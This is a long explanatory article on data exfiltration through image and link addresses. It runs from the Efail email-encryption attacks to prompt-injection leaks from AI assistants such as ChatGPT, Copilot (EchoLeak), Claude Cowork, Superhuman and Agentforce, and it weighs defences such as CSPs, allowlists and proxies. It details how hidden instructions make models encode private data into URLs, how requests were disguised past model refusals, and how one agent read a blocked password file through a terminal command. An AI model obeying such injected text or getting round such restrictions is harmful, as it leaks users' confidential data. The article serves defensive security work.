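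The paper describes two kinds of attack. One, direct exfiltration, exploits mail programs that mistakenly mix a stranger's HTML with a private message. An email can have several parts, not all of them encrypted. Thunderbird, Postbox, MailMate, Apple Mail and Apple's iOS mail program decrypted the encrypted part and joined it to the others in a single web page. An unencrypted part written by the attacker could therefore begin an image address that continued into the decrypted text. The strength of the encryption made no difference, because the attacker left the encrypted part unchanged.

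Apple's two programs loaded images by default, so the attack worked when the victim opened the message. In Thunderbird and Postbox, the victim also had to click somewhere in the message. Thunderbird had contained the flaw since its first version in 2003.

The gadget attack exploits the encryption itself, which was assumed to stop anyone from usefully editing a message they could not read. Both standards used older methods that encrypt a message in blocks and let someone without the key change the result in a predictable way. If the attacker flips one bit in an encrypted block, the program flips the corresponding bit of readable text when it decrypts. An attacker who knows the text of a block can therefore change it into different text, and email programs begin their messages with standard lines that are easy to guess. Each change also scrambles a neighbouring block, but the attacker can make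 the program ignore the scrambled text.

S/MIME had no built-in check for such editing. Digital signatures did not help, because an attacker could strip the signature and programs would still display the message. OpenPGP did have a check, but when it failed, several programs showed a warning and still displayed the message, so the request was sent despite the warning. OpenPGP also compresses text before encrypting it, which makes the contents of a block harder to guess. EFAIL, the researchers' website, puts the success rate against OpenPGP at about one attempt in three. Against S/MIME, a single hostile email could expose up to 500 stored ones.

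Poddebniak and colleagues found ways to extract decrypted text from 23 of the 35 S/MIME clients they tested and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP clients. In some of the affected clients, the user also had to do something else, such as allow images to load. In most, the victim normally only had to open the message, so Efail falls just short of the strict definition of zero-click.

Gmail is among the S/MIME clients that the paper lists as leaking without such help. Google had been running its image proxy for more than four years by then. The paper doesn't discuss the proxy, but one would expect this result because the proxy passes on the full address of every image.

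### Why blocking images was not enough

Many of the tested clients blocked remote images by default, which should have made them safe, so the researchers looked for other requests the clients would make. They tried a long list of HTML elements, some taken from Cardwell's Email Privacy Tester, and got past the blocking in 22 of 48 clients. CSS properties got past the blocking in 11 clients. Three clients blocked a remote image in an ordinary message but loaded it when the message was encrypted.

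Mosaico's test in 2016 had found no such leaks, but the Efail team tried many more programs with a larger collection of elements. The bypasses also seem to have been little known. Poddebniak and colleagues searched more than ten million spam emails from 1997 to 2018 and found only ordinary remote images. This suggests that spammers, who want to reach millions of people cheaply, weren't using the bypasses. But it is poor evidence about a government that wants to read one journalist's mail, because an email sent to a single target is unlikely to end up in a spam archive.

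Some requests did not come from HTML, so blocking every picture and style sheet would not have stopped them. S/MIME uses certificates to establish who signed a message, and a client that lacks one may download it from an address given in the message. Seven clients did so from a server that the researchers controlled.

The safest course, according to the EFAIL website, was to remove the keys from the email client and decrypt messages in a separate program, which would not fetch anything. This meant copying each encrypted message across by hand. An easier option was to switch off HTML, so that the client displayed incoming messages as plain text. This closed the most obvious exfiltration routes, but not those that involve certificates.

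Even a careful user could not rely on these measures alone. An email to five people is encrypted so that all five and the sender can read it, and an attacker needs only one of the six to have a vulnerable client.

### Patches and new standards

The researchers began informing developers in November 2017, and several had released fixes by May 2018, when the attack became public. EFAIL described these as specific hotfixes and warned that further attacks might follow. Others soon published ways to bypass the fixes in Thunderbird and Apple Mail. In a December 2018 talk, *Attacking end-to-end email encryption*, the team reported that 40 of 47 clients had some channel that needed no user action, and judged the clients' S/MIME defences insufficient.

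Closing channels one at a time is a weak defence when the attacker needs only one. The researchers called for the IETF to provide a new standard, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2018), where several of them worked. Blocking every request would have stopped the attacks in the paper, but an attacker who can edit encrypted mail could also put malicious code in an attachment and wait for the recipient to open it elsewhere.

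The lasting remedy for the gadget attack is authenticated encryption, which lets a program detect any change to the encrypted text. Drafts of new versions of S/MIME and OpenPGP adopted it in response to Efail. The S/MIME draft recommended AES-GCM, a widely used method. The OpenPGP draft proposed authenticated encryption, discouraged the old format that had no check for changes, and advised that programs not show users text that had failed a check.

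Authenticated encryption protects a message only if the program finishes checking it for tampering before using the text. OpenPGP programs could pass on a large message piece by piece while still decrypting it, so an image request might leave before the program discovered that someone had altered the text. Poddebniak and colleagues recommended disabling this piecemeal output for email, because messages are small enough to decrypt in full before displaying them. Withholding the text until the program has verified it prevents a forged image address from triggering a request.

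Direct exfiltration needs a separate remedy, because the encrypted part arrives unaltered and passes the integrity check. The researchers proposed that email programs never combine message parts with different security properties, a rule similar to the one browsers use to keep websites apart. The S/MIME draft included a warning to treat the parts of a mixed message as if they came from different sources.

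This is harder in companies where a gateway decrypts mail before it reaches the employee's client, because the client then cannot tell which part was encrypted. Of the 48 clients, 17 joined the parts of a message in a way that would have leaked the decrypted text if the gateway had simply put it in place of the encrypted part. The researchers were able to test two gateways. One had an insecure configuration, and they found a way to extract the text. The other displayed only the first part of a message and turned the rest into attachments, and they found no direct attack on it in the time they had.

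## 2023 to 2024: chat assistants render images and previews

In the Efail attacks, private text ended up in an image address because email programs mishandled encrypted messages. In 2023, AI assistants began to leak data in the same way, this time because their makers had deliberately let them display Markdown images and read strangers' web pages. Between April and September, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the problem to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google each fixed it within ten weeks of his report, while OpenAI took eight months to release a partial fix.

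### First reports and first fixes

Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, found the flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, a few days before Rehberger found it independently. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes Samoilenko's version. A hostile website secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the answer included a one-pixel image with chat data in its address.

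ChatGPT's plugins soon let a stranger's text enter the conversation without any pasting, because these add-ons could fetch web pages and video transcripts. Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins* describes a web page that made ChatGPT summarise the earlier conversation and send the summary out in an image address. He had reported the image flaw to OpenAI on 9 April and warned that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

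Microsoft accepted a similar report about Bing Chat, which Rehberger had sent a day earlier. Bing Chat could discuss the web page a user was viewing, so anyone who could post a comment or an advertisement there could give it instructions. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* demonstrates an attack in which the image appears only after a couple more exchanges, when the user has less reason to connect it with the page. Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. He found a new Content Security Policy that allowed images from only four Microsoft hosts, which Bing Chat needed for the pictures it generated. Microsoft may have made other changes that he could not see.

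Anthropic was faster, closing Rehberger's report of the flaw in its assistant, Claude, two weeks after he submitted it on 12 July. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude stopped loading Markdown images automatically and displayed a "Show Image" button instead.

Google's assistant, Bard, already had a content security policy (CSP) when it was connected to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. An attacker could share a malicious document with a user without their consent, and Bard might then read it. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that the policy allowed images from any Google subdomain, including one where anyone can run a small program, so Rehberger used a program there to collect the data. He reported this on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix when he asked a month later. The policy had not changed and Bard still displayed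 images, so he concluded that Google had probably started filtering data out of the image URLs.

Rehberger argued in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that a fix would have been easy for OpenAI in April, but had become harder as more and more plugins came to rely on ChatGPT displaying their images.

The security firm PromptArmor reported the flaw to Writer, a smaller company that makes an AI writing assistant, on 29 November 2023. Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue because customers' accounts could not access websites. PromptArmor said that paid accounts had the same flaw, and published its findings on 15 December. Four days later, it heard that images and clickable links could no longer be used to exfiltrate data.

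### OpenAI's check before each image

OpenAI's first fix appeared in December 2023, the day after Rehberger demonstrated the theft live with a volunteer. It was an automated request hold. When an answer contained an image, the ChatGPT web page first sent the image's address to an OpenAI server and waited for a safety check. If the address failed the check, the browser never requested the image. Unlike Outlook's button, this hold required no decision from the user and lasted only as long as the check. It also gave OpenAI a record of suspicious addresses, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* points out.

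OpenAI did not publish its criteria, so Rehberger tested the check with a separate image address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits. ChatGPT loaded nine of the 36. The check judged each address separately, and none of them contained private data, but the order in which ChatGPT requested them could spell out such data. Rehberger sent the word "hi" this way.

This leak was slow and easy to notice, and Rehberger suggested limiting the number of images in an answer. His 2026 Embrace The Red account, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, mentions two further obstacles for the attacker. A browser may reuse a stored picture instead of requesting it again, which hides a repeated letter, and requests can arrive out of order. But a login code has only six digits, so even a slow leak can be serious.

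The more important gap was that the check ran only when a ChatGPT app requested it, and some apps did not. The iPhone app still loaded images unchecked in December 2023. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that the Mac app OpenAI released in 2024 did the same. By then ChatGPT could also remember things between conversations. A hostile web page could plant an instruction in that memory that made ChatGPT keep sending out what the user typed in later conversations.

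Rehberger suspected OpenAI had put the check in the user's program so that answers could still appear word by word. He thought a check on OpenAI's servers might be better because it would protect every app at once. Displaying an answer before it is complete is also risky. According to Willison, a researcher found in 2025 that the word-by-word display in GitLab Duo, an assistant for programmers, could let dangerous HTML past a filter. For a similar reason, Efail's discoverers had advised against piecemeal output in OpenPGP.

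OpenAI improved the check around August 2025, and it now relies mainly on whether an address was already known from the public web.

### Where a defence can act

A leak through a Markdown image has four stages. The assistant retrieves an attacker's text, the model writes an image address containing private data, the chat program converts the Markdown into an HTML image, and the browser requests that image. A defence at either of the first two stages has to stop the model from reading or obeying the attacker's text, which no one can do reliably. At the last two stages, ordinary program code can prevent the request whatever the model has written.

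| Defence | When it acts | What the user loses | What can still leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop images from the answer | During conversion | Charts and product pictures | Data in links, or in images that another feature loads |
| Show addresses as plain text | During conversion | Pictures and working citations | Data in an address that the user copies into a browser |
| Rewrite image addresses to a proxy | During conversion | Little | The full address, unless the proxy refuses it |
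| Restrict the browser with a CSP | Before the request | Pictures from sites not on the list | Data sent to a listed site |
| Require a click | Before the request | Time, for every picture | Data in any image the user agrees to load |

GitHub dropped images from Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed the fix on 12 June. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* concludes that the assistant no longer displayed Markdown images at all, whereas Willison describes the fix as a ban on images from untrusted domains. Programmers lose little either way because they mostly want text and code, but a shopping assistant would be much less useful without product pictures.

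Removing Markdown images is not enough if the chat program has another way to load pictures. *Takedown* (2025), a study of AI coding agents, found one in an agent that could draw diagrams with Mermaid. These diagrams can include pictures from outside addresses, and the agent loaded them without asking the user. Email developers had faced the same problem with table backgrounds and style sheets.

Amazon went further with its business assistant, Amazon Q, and stopped displaying clickable links. This removes another way for data to leave, but it makes the assistant's sources much less convenient to check. Users can still copy an address into a browser, but that also sends any private data in the address to the server.

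A proxy like Gmail's would help against this attack only if it also inspected each address and refused to fetch some of them, which would make it another form of request hold.

The browser enforces the CSP on every image in the page, whichever feature put it there. Outsiders can also read the policy, as Rehberger could with Bing Chat's, whereas OpenAI kept its criteria secret. The CSP's weakness is its list of approved sites, which failed in several products in 2025 and early 2026. It also doesn't protect a phone app that loads images itself, so the app's developer has to build a separate defence. Anthropic fixed a leak through images in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024, more than a year after dealing with the original report.

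### From a leak on display to a leak on a click

Anthropic's "Show Image" button changed a zero-click leak into one that required a click. Before, an image in Claude's answer sent its data as soon as the answer appeared. With the button, it sent the data only when the user clicked, as an ordinary link does.

Requiring a click was a real improvement, because the attack fails if the user doesn't click. Rehberger still called the fix imperfect. Like Outlook's button in 2003, "Show Image" does not show the user what data the request would send, and that data may now be far more valuable than proof that a message was opened. A user who has asked for a chart also has good reason to click.

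Links have the same problem. People click on an assistant's links to check its sources, which is usually sensible, but a link's visible text may be only "Source 2", which hides the address.

PromptArmor recommends that chat programs show the full address of an outside image and ask for approval before loading it. This would expose `code=493817`, but the attacker can have the model encode the data to look like the meaningless strings in many ordinary addresses. In the Bing Chat demonstration, the address contained an encoded summary of the conversation.

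In February 2024 Rehberger found that a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's mailbox and put what it found into a link, written in characters that the screen does not display. Even a user who read the whole address would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. A warning about such a link can inform the user only if a program first decodes the address and displays its contents, and a program that can do that could often block the request itself. Rehberger advises that assistants acting on a user's behalf show both the action and the data involved before acting.

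### Link previews

Many people use assistants through messaging programs such as Slack, Discord and Telegram, where a link can leak data without a click. These programs automatically fetch posted links to show a preview, usually the page's title and a picture. If an assistant posts a link with private data in its address, the preview request sends that data to the linked site, even if nobody reads the reply. The request often comes from the messaging company's servers, so a CSP in the user's browser can't block it.

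Rehberger noticed this in April 2023 while building a chatbot for Discord. He posted links to his own server in several programs, and Discord, Slack, Skype, Microsoft Teams, Telegram and Signal all fetched them. He published the log entries in *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots* on Embrace The Red. Telegram and Signal requested the first few letters of the address, then a longer piece, and so on within about two seconds, so they were evidently fetching it while he typed.

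In August 2024 he published *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* on Embrace The Red, a fuller warning with instructions for developers. "Unfurling" is Slack's word for showing a preview. The risk was not widely known. Willison (2024), who had collected such attacks for more than a year, wrote in a note with the same title that he had not thought of this one before.

Developers have been able to prevent this in Slack by turning off two settings when their programs post messages: `unfurl_links` for pages of text and `unfurl_media` for images, video and audio. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that both should be off because Slack's servers must otherwise fetch every link to find out which kind it is. The page now also suggests considering this for messages written by a language model.

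Users can hide previews with a separate setting, described in Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*. Slack describes it as changing what appears on the user's screen and does not promise that its servers will stop fetching links. A user worried about leaks therefore shouldn't rely on it.

Telegram also lets developers disable the link preview for a message, according to its *linkPreviewOptions Class Reference*. If a program leaves the preview on and doesn't specify a URL, Telegram uses the first one in the text. *LinkPreviewOptions* documents the same option in python-telegram-bot, a popular toolkit for writing Telegram bots.

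With these switches, the user loses only the link's title and picture. The link still works, and links posted by other people keep their previews. Clicking the link can still leak the data, but the leak no longer happens automatically. Showing the address as plain text does not prevent the automatic leak, because messaging programs look for addresses in plain text and fetch them.

The switches protect users only if developers use them. In February 2026 PromptArmor examined OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people control through messaging programs. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw leaked data through previews in its default Telegram configuration. Users who knew about the problem could easily prevent it by adding one line, `linkPreview: false`, to a settings file. But most people never change a default, and this one was unsafe eighteen months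 after Rehberger's warning.

PromptArmor also set up a website where people can test their own combination of agent and messaging program. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the other affected platforms. The test results come only from people who choose to run the test and report it, so they can show that a combination is unsafe but not how common such leaks are.

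PromptArmor thinks messaging companies and agent developers share the responsibility, and it wants messaging programs to let people turn previews off for a whole channel. This seems better than relying on each developer to remember to turn them off for every message. A company could then create one channel for its assistants, where a badly written bot would pose no more risk from previews than a good one.

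### The same flaw in new products

By December 2024 Rehberger had found the image flaw in eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Discord and five Google services. He called it one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models. The fixes were public by then, but new products kept appearing without them.

Amp Code, an AI coding agent from Sourcegraph, is one example. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes how an old demonstration of Rehberger's worked on it without changes in 2025. A comment in source code could make Amp open a file of passwords and keys, then send the contents out in an image address. The underlying model refused some attempts to read and leak secrets, but Rehberger got past the refusals by disguising the request. He contacted Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025, and the company quickly fixed the flaw.

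HuggingChat, a program for chatting with many different models, had the flaw later that year. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates an attack on a user who uploads a file of confidential quarterly figures, adds a web page of customer reviews, and asks how to win back a customer who left a bad one. Hidden text on the page instructs the model to include a one-pixel image, and the request for that image sends out the figures in its address. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Hugging Face, which makes HuggingChat, on 1 December 2025. It received no response and published the details to warn users. One of its two recommendations was a strict CSP, which Microsoft had introduced for Bing Chat in 2023.

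Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, still displayed Markdown images from external sites in August 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* mentions this only as a second exfiltration route, after a more direct one through the tool Rovo uses to open web pages. Atlassian had thanked PromptArmor for its report in May but had not followed up.

The problem recurs partly because some companies do not regard the behaviour as a fault. xAI closed Rehberger's 2024 reports about its assistant Grok as informational. In 2025, a researcher who had reported image leaks in Google's programming tool Antigravity said that Google had called them intended behaviour, although Google had fixed the same flaw in Bard two years earlier. Google later listed data theft through prompt injection among Antigravity's known issues and said it was working on fixes.

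The other reason is that displaying Markdown images is convenient for developers, and each team that builds a new app has to know that it is dangerous. OpenAI's check was missing from its own phone and Mac apps, and Rehberger notes that developers still have to use a defence even when their company has a good one.

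## 2025 to early 2026: lists of approved sites and how they failed

By 2025 several large AI assistants used a list of approved sites, the defence Microsoft gave Bing Chat in 2023. Some had the browser enforce the list through a Content Security Policy (CSP), and others checked outgoing traffic with a separate program. Between January 2025 and January 2026, security researchers got private data past such lists in five well-known products, each time by sending it to an approved site and collecting it from there.

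### EchoLeak and its four safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may read that email while looking for an answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, built an attack that exploits this with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past four safeguards.

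Copilot first ran incoming text through classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise injected instructions. Microsoft assumed a hostile email would look as if it were written for an AI. Aim Labs' email was worded as a request to the employee who received it and never mentioned Copilot. Work email is full of requests, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one would probably also block many legitimate messages. Ravia adds that good examples for training such classifiers are scarce.

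Copilot also had a sanitiser that removed links to outside sites from its answers. It caught links with the address directly after the text, but missed those using Markdown's other form, which puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote. A link in that form could leak data if the user clicked it.

The sanitiser was also supposed to remove external images, but it missed those written in the same alternative notation, which made the attack zero-click. It searched the Markdown for known patterns, while a different program decided what counted as an image. If the sanitiser had worked on the finished HTML, every image would have had the same form, however the model had written it.

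The CSP then blocked the image because the outsider's server was not on the list. But the list was much longer than Bing Chat's, with 29 different entries, including 11 wildcards that each covered every subdomain of a site. Fourteen entries appeared twice, which suggests that nobody had reviewed the list as a whole.

Aim Labs found a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company websites, that would fetch any address given to it. Microsoft had assumed that a request to one of its own sites would end there. The SharePoint service worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a similar service in Microsoft Teams had no such restriction. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the CSP allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data. Bing was also on the list, and two later attacks, SearchLeak and ReLeak,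 used it to forward requests.

Willison (2025) calls the Teams service an open redirect, a page that sends the browser to any address. Ravia says that Microsoft's server fetched the address itself, and that the browser would not have followed a redirect here. This difference matters for defence because the CSP cannot block a request that comes from Teams' server.

Aim Labs made the attack more practical by dividing the email into sections on many common office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions. Aim Labs also included a request that the reader not refer to the email, and Copilot then left it out of the sources it cited.

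Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made some repairs in April and completed the fix in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. According to Ravia, Aim Labs knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

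Ravia considers EchoLeak a new kind of attack, an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside a company makes the model use data from inside it. He argues that a precise name helps people build a precise defence, as "stack overflow" did for one type of memory error. Willison sees no need for a new term because he regards this as the familiar weakness behind all prompt injection. Willison is right about the cause, but Ravia's description is still useful because ordinary code outside the model can record when an outsider's email and a confidential file went into the same answer, and apply stricter checks to that answer.

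### Which safeguard would have stopped it

Reddy and Gujral compare eight safeguards with six parts of the attack. In a table, they mark whether each safeguard is expected to stop each part, expected to fail, or not relevant to it. In the version below, "misuse of private data" is Ravia's scope violation, and "Teams detour" is the request through the approved site.

| Safeguard | Should stop | Should fail to stop |
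| --- | --- | --- |
| Label outside text so that the model treats it as data | Misuse of private data, evasion of the classifier | Zero-click leak |
| Use only internal sources by default | Misuse of private data, evasion of link removal | Zero-click leak |
| Allow only safe formatting in answers | Misuse of private data, evasion of the classifier and of link removal | Image loading, zero-click leak |
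| List allowed or forbidden addresses | Evasion of link removal, Teams detour, zero-click leak | Image loading |
| Strict CSP | Image loading, Teams detour, zero-click leak | |
| Image proxy that accepts only signed addresses | Image loading, Teams detour, zero-click leak | |
| Human approval for outside content | Everything except the Teams detour, which it does not concern | |
| Egress monitoring for personal data and addresses | | Zero-click leak |

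The marks are predictions, which Reddy and Gujral describe as theoretical in the table's caption. The text beside the table mentions "our tests", but they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments.

The prediction about a strict CSP is the least convincing, because Copilot had a CSP and the Teams detour went through a site it allowed. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the maker's own sites, without wildcards. Microsoft could have followed that advice and still listed the exact Teams host that forwarded the data, since Teams is a Microsoft product. A strict CSP prevents this only if the person writing it already knows that the service forwards data.

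Human approval is also less effective in practice than it appears in the table. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

Egress monitoring, by contrast, may deserve a better rating than Reddy and Gujral give it. They do not explain why it should fail, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend scanning answers for passwords and personal data before displaying them. A monitor that only records traffic would act too late to stop a leak, but one that holds requests until they have been checked could prevent some leaks.

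The proxy that accepts only signed addresses is the most persuasive of these defences. If the assistant's program signs the addresses of genuine pictures in advance, the model cannot forge a signature for a new address that contains a login code. The defence fails if the program automatically signs the addresses the model writes.

### Approved sites that store what they receive

Data can also get from an approved site to an outsider without being forwarded. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms, Google's survey tool, uses the same host and accepts answers written into a web address. Loading an image normally only reads from a server, but requesting one of these addresses submits the form. Willison (2026) notes that Google Forms stores data that arrives this way.

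PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the firm's researchers created a form and sent the victim an email with hidden instructions, which the victim did not have to open. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant added the contents of other emails to the form's address and used that address as the source of an image. The browser's request for the image submitted the emails to the form as answers. A single reply from the assistant could leak several sensitive emails in full or parts of more than 40.

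The owner of the form doesn't need a server or a domain, which makes this route easier to use than most.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the affected features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. It released more fixes until 11 January 2026, partly because PromptArmor had found further problems. One of the leaks in Superhuman's products did not involve the list. The email assistant could open web pages to answer questions about current events, and it would open any address, so an outsider could have the data sent to their own server.

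Anthropic had a similar problem with a site it could not remove from its list. Claude Cowork is an agent for everyday office work that runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from most of the user's files. A proxy let the virtual machine contact only approved hosts, including Anthropic's API at `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. But the API also stores files in the account whose key comes with the request. An outsider could include their own key in a hostile document, and Cowork would upload the user's files to the outsider's account.

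Rehberger had found this flaw in October 2025, before Cowork existed, in a Claude feature that runs code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the feature's default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of sites where programmers download software, plus Anthropic's own service. Each upload could contain up to 30 megabytes, while an image address usually holds only a few thousand characters. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake.

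Cowork launched in January 2026 with the flaw still unfixed. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the theft of a loan document. The user uploaded a file with hidden instructions, as someone might after finding a useful template online, but did not have to approve any later step. Claude resisted some attempts. Rehberger's attack worked at first, then failed for a long time until he disguised it better. PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in its main demonstration, but in a separate test it also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records.

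### A lapsed domain and a public request log

In September 2025 the security firm Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product for working with customer records. Noma put instructions in a web form that anyone can use to contact a company's sales team. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it followed the instructions and wrote customer data into an image address.

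Salesforce's CSP should have blocked the image, but it still allowed `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, anyone could have bought the domain for $5. Noma's researchers registered it, and the browser sent them the data because the CSP checked only the domain's name, not who owned it.

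The list in Google's Antigravity, an AI tool for programmers, had a different fault. Antigravity's agent could open web pages in a browser, and the default list of allowed sites included `webhook.site`, which gives anyone an address and shows them every request sent to it. Programmers use the site to test their software, so its inclusion is understandable, but it is one of the worst sites to allow if the list is meant to keep data in. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a hostile guide on the web makes the agent collect passwords and code and open a `webhook.site` address that contains them.

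Another restriction failed in the same demonstration. Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from reading the file that held the passwords, but this applied only to its normal file-reading tool. When that tool was blocked, the agent printed the file with a terminal command instead. PromptArmor also found three ways to get data out without using the browser. It did not report the attack to Google privately because Google already warned new users that Antigravity could leak data.

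### When a list is safe

These cases show that an allowlist is safe only if no service on it lets an outsider read anything that the program can send there. A service can fail this condition even if its owner is honest. Google and Microsoft had no part in the thefts through Google Forms and Teams, and both services worked normally. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after the Cowork leak. It had thought of its list as a filter for destinations, and now regards each entry as permission to use every function at that site.

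Even small signals from an approved site can leak data. If the site let users publish pages and see how often each one was visited, an outsider could create ten pages, one for each digit, and learn the digits of a login code from the visits. Rehberger's trick against OpenAI's image check in 2023 worked in much the same way.

Whether a list of approved sites is safe also depends on what the program can send. An image in a chat window can send only what fits in its web address. An agent that runs commands can also upload files and sign in with an attacker's password or key, so a list that is safe for a chat window may be unsafe for an agent.

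| Question about the approved site | Example where the answer was yes |
| --- | --- |
| Does any part of it fetch an address that a request contains? | Microsoft Teams |
| Can a request store data where an outsider can read it? | Google Forms, Anthropic's file storage |
| Does it show strangers a log of requests? | `webhook.site` |
| Could the domain pass to a new owner? | `my-salesforce-cms.com` |

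Someone could answer all four questions in an afternoon for a host that only delivers a company's own icons, but a large domain is much harder to check. The entry `*.sharepoint.com` covers a separate subdomain for every customer, including any outsider who becomes one. The wildcard for Teams covered a forwarding service at an address that few people outside Microsoft would have had reason to know. Checking such an entry properly would require an inventory of every host under it, every function on each host, and every way each function handles the addresses and data it receives.

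The company that writes the list often doesn't run the listed site. Superhuman could not inspect Google's code and had no say over new features at `docs.google.com`. An entry that passes the check today may fail it after an update. The safest response is to list less of the site. Superhuman might have been able to allow only the paths it needed on `docs.google.com` and leave out Google Forms. A company can also copy the few pictures it needs to its own server, but that server must not forward requests. PromptArmor gave this warning to Notion, the maker of a note-taking program, when it recommended a strong CSP.

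A proxy may be unable to read enough of its traffic to apply a finer rule. Pluto Security examined how Cowork's traffic left the virtual machine and found that the proxy decrypted only requests to Anthropic's own service. For GitHub and for PyPI and npm, two sites that distribute software, the proxy checked the host name and let the encrypted connection through, so it could not distinguish a download from an upload. People with accounts can publish on all three sites. Rehberger had warned in October 2025 that other entries on Claude's default list might allow leaks like the one he found.

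### Fixes, and the cost of a short list

Anthropic's fix for Cowork keeps Anthropic's service on the list but removes the dangerous function. A proxy in the virtual machine now checks each request to the service and passes it only if it carries the token issued for that session, so it rejects an outsider's key. The proxy also blocks options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, since such fetches could forward data. Rehberger had suggested in October that Claude should be able to contact only the logged-in user's account. Anthropic put the check on the user's side because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

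Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's Copilot now removes footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, and that companies can reportedly keep outside messages out of some answers. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that turns off images and clickable links altogether in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. The setting is meant to prevent data theft.

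Salesforce received Noma's report on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing a new list, Trusted URLs, on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also recovered the expired domain (The Hacker News, 2025). Agentforce now checks the addresses in an answer before displaying it and replaces any unlisted one with "[URL_REDACTED]", so the browser cannot request the address and the user cannot click it. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that this applies to links, Markdown images, and addresses in HTML and style sheets. The protection covers only what Agentforce displays, so an agent that can send data through a tool still needs another safeguard.

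Users lose some links and pictures when the list of approved sites is short. Salesforce made its list of trusted URLs mandatory, and TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* told administrators to add every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption. That gives a busy administrator a strong reason to add whole sites quickly. PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where users can publish, and recommends allowing images from a site only if the agent is meant to show them.

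Salesforce's own instructions are less careful. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators who have connected Google Drive to list their outside sources, and its example is `https://docs.google.com`, the host through which Superhuman users' emails leaked. Agentforce Coworker may not have the same flaw, because an administrator can allow a site's links without allowing its images. But a link to a form can submit private data if the user clicks it. It is also hard to keep the list short, since people who work in Google Docs need links to their documents.

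### What a list still stops

Allowlists are stronger than these failures may suggest. Ordinary code compares each address with the list, so an attacker must find an approved service that forwards requests, however well the injected instructions are written. Aim Labs got past Copilot's classifier by rewording an email, but to get past the CSP it had to search Microsoft's services for one that forwarded requests, and the first one it found worked only with the victim's help.

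In Anthropic's own tests on a prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prepared request into Claude Code. The request contained routine steps and, hidden among them, an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside server. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 trials. It had little reason to refuse because the request came from its own user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the passwords out of reach.

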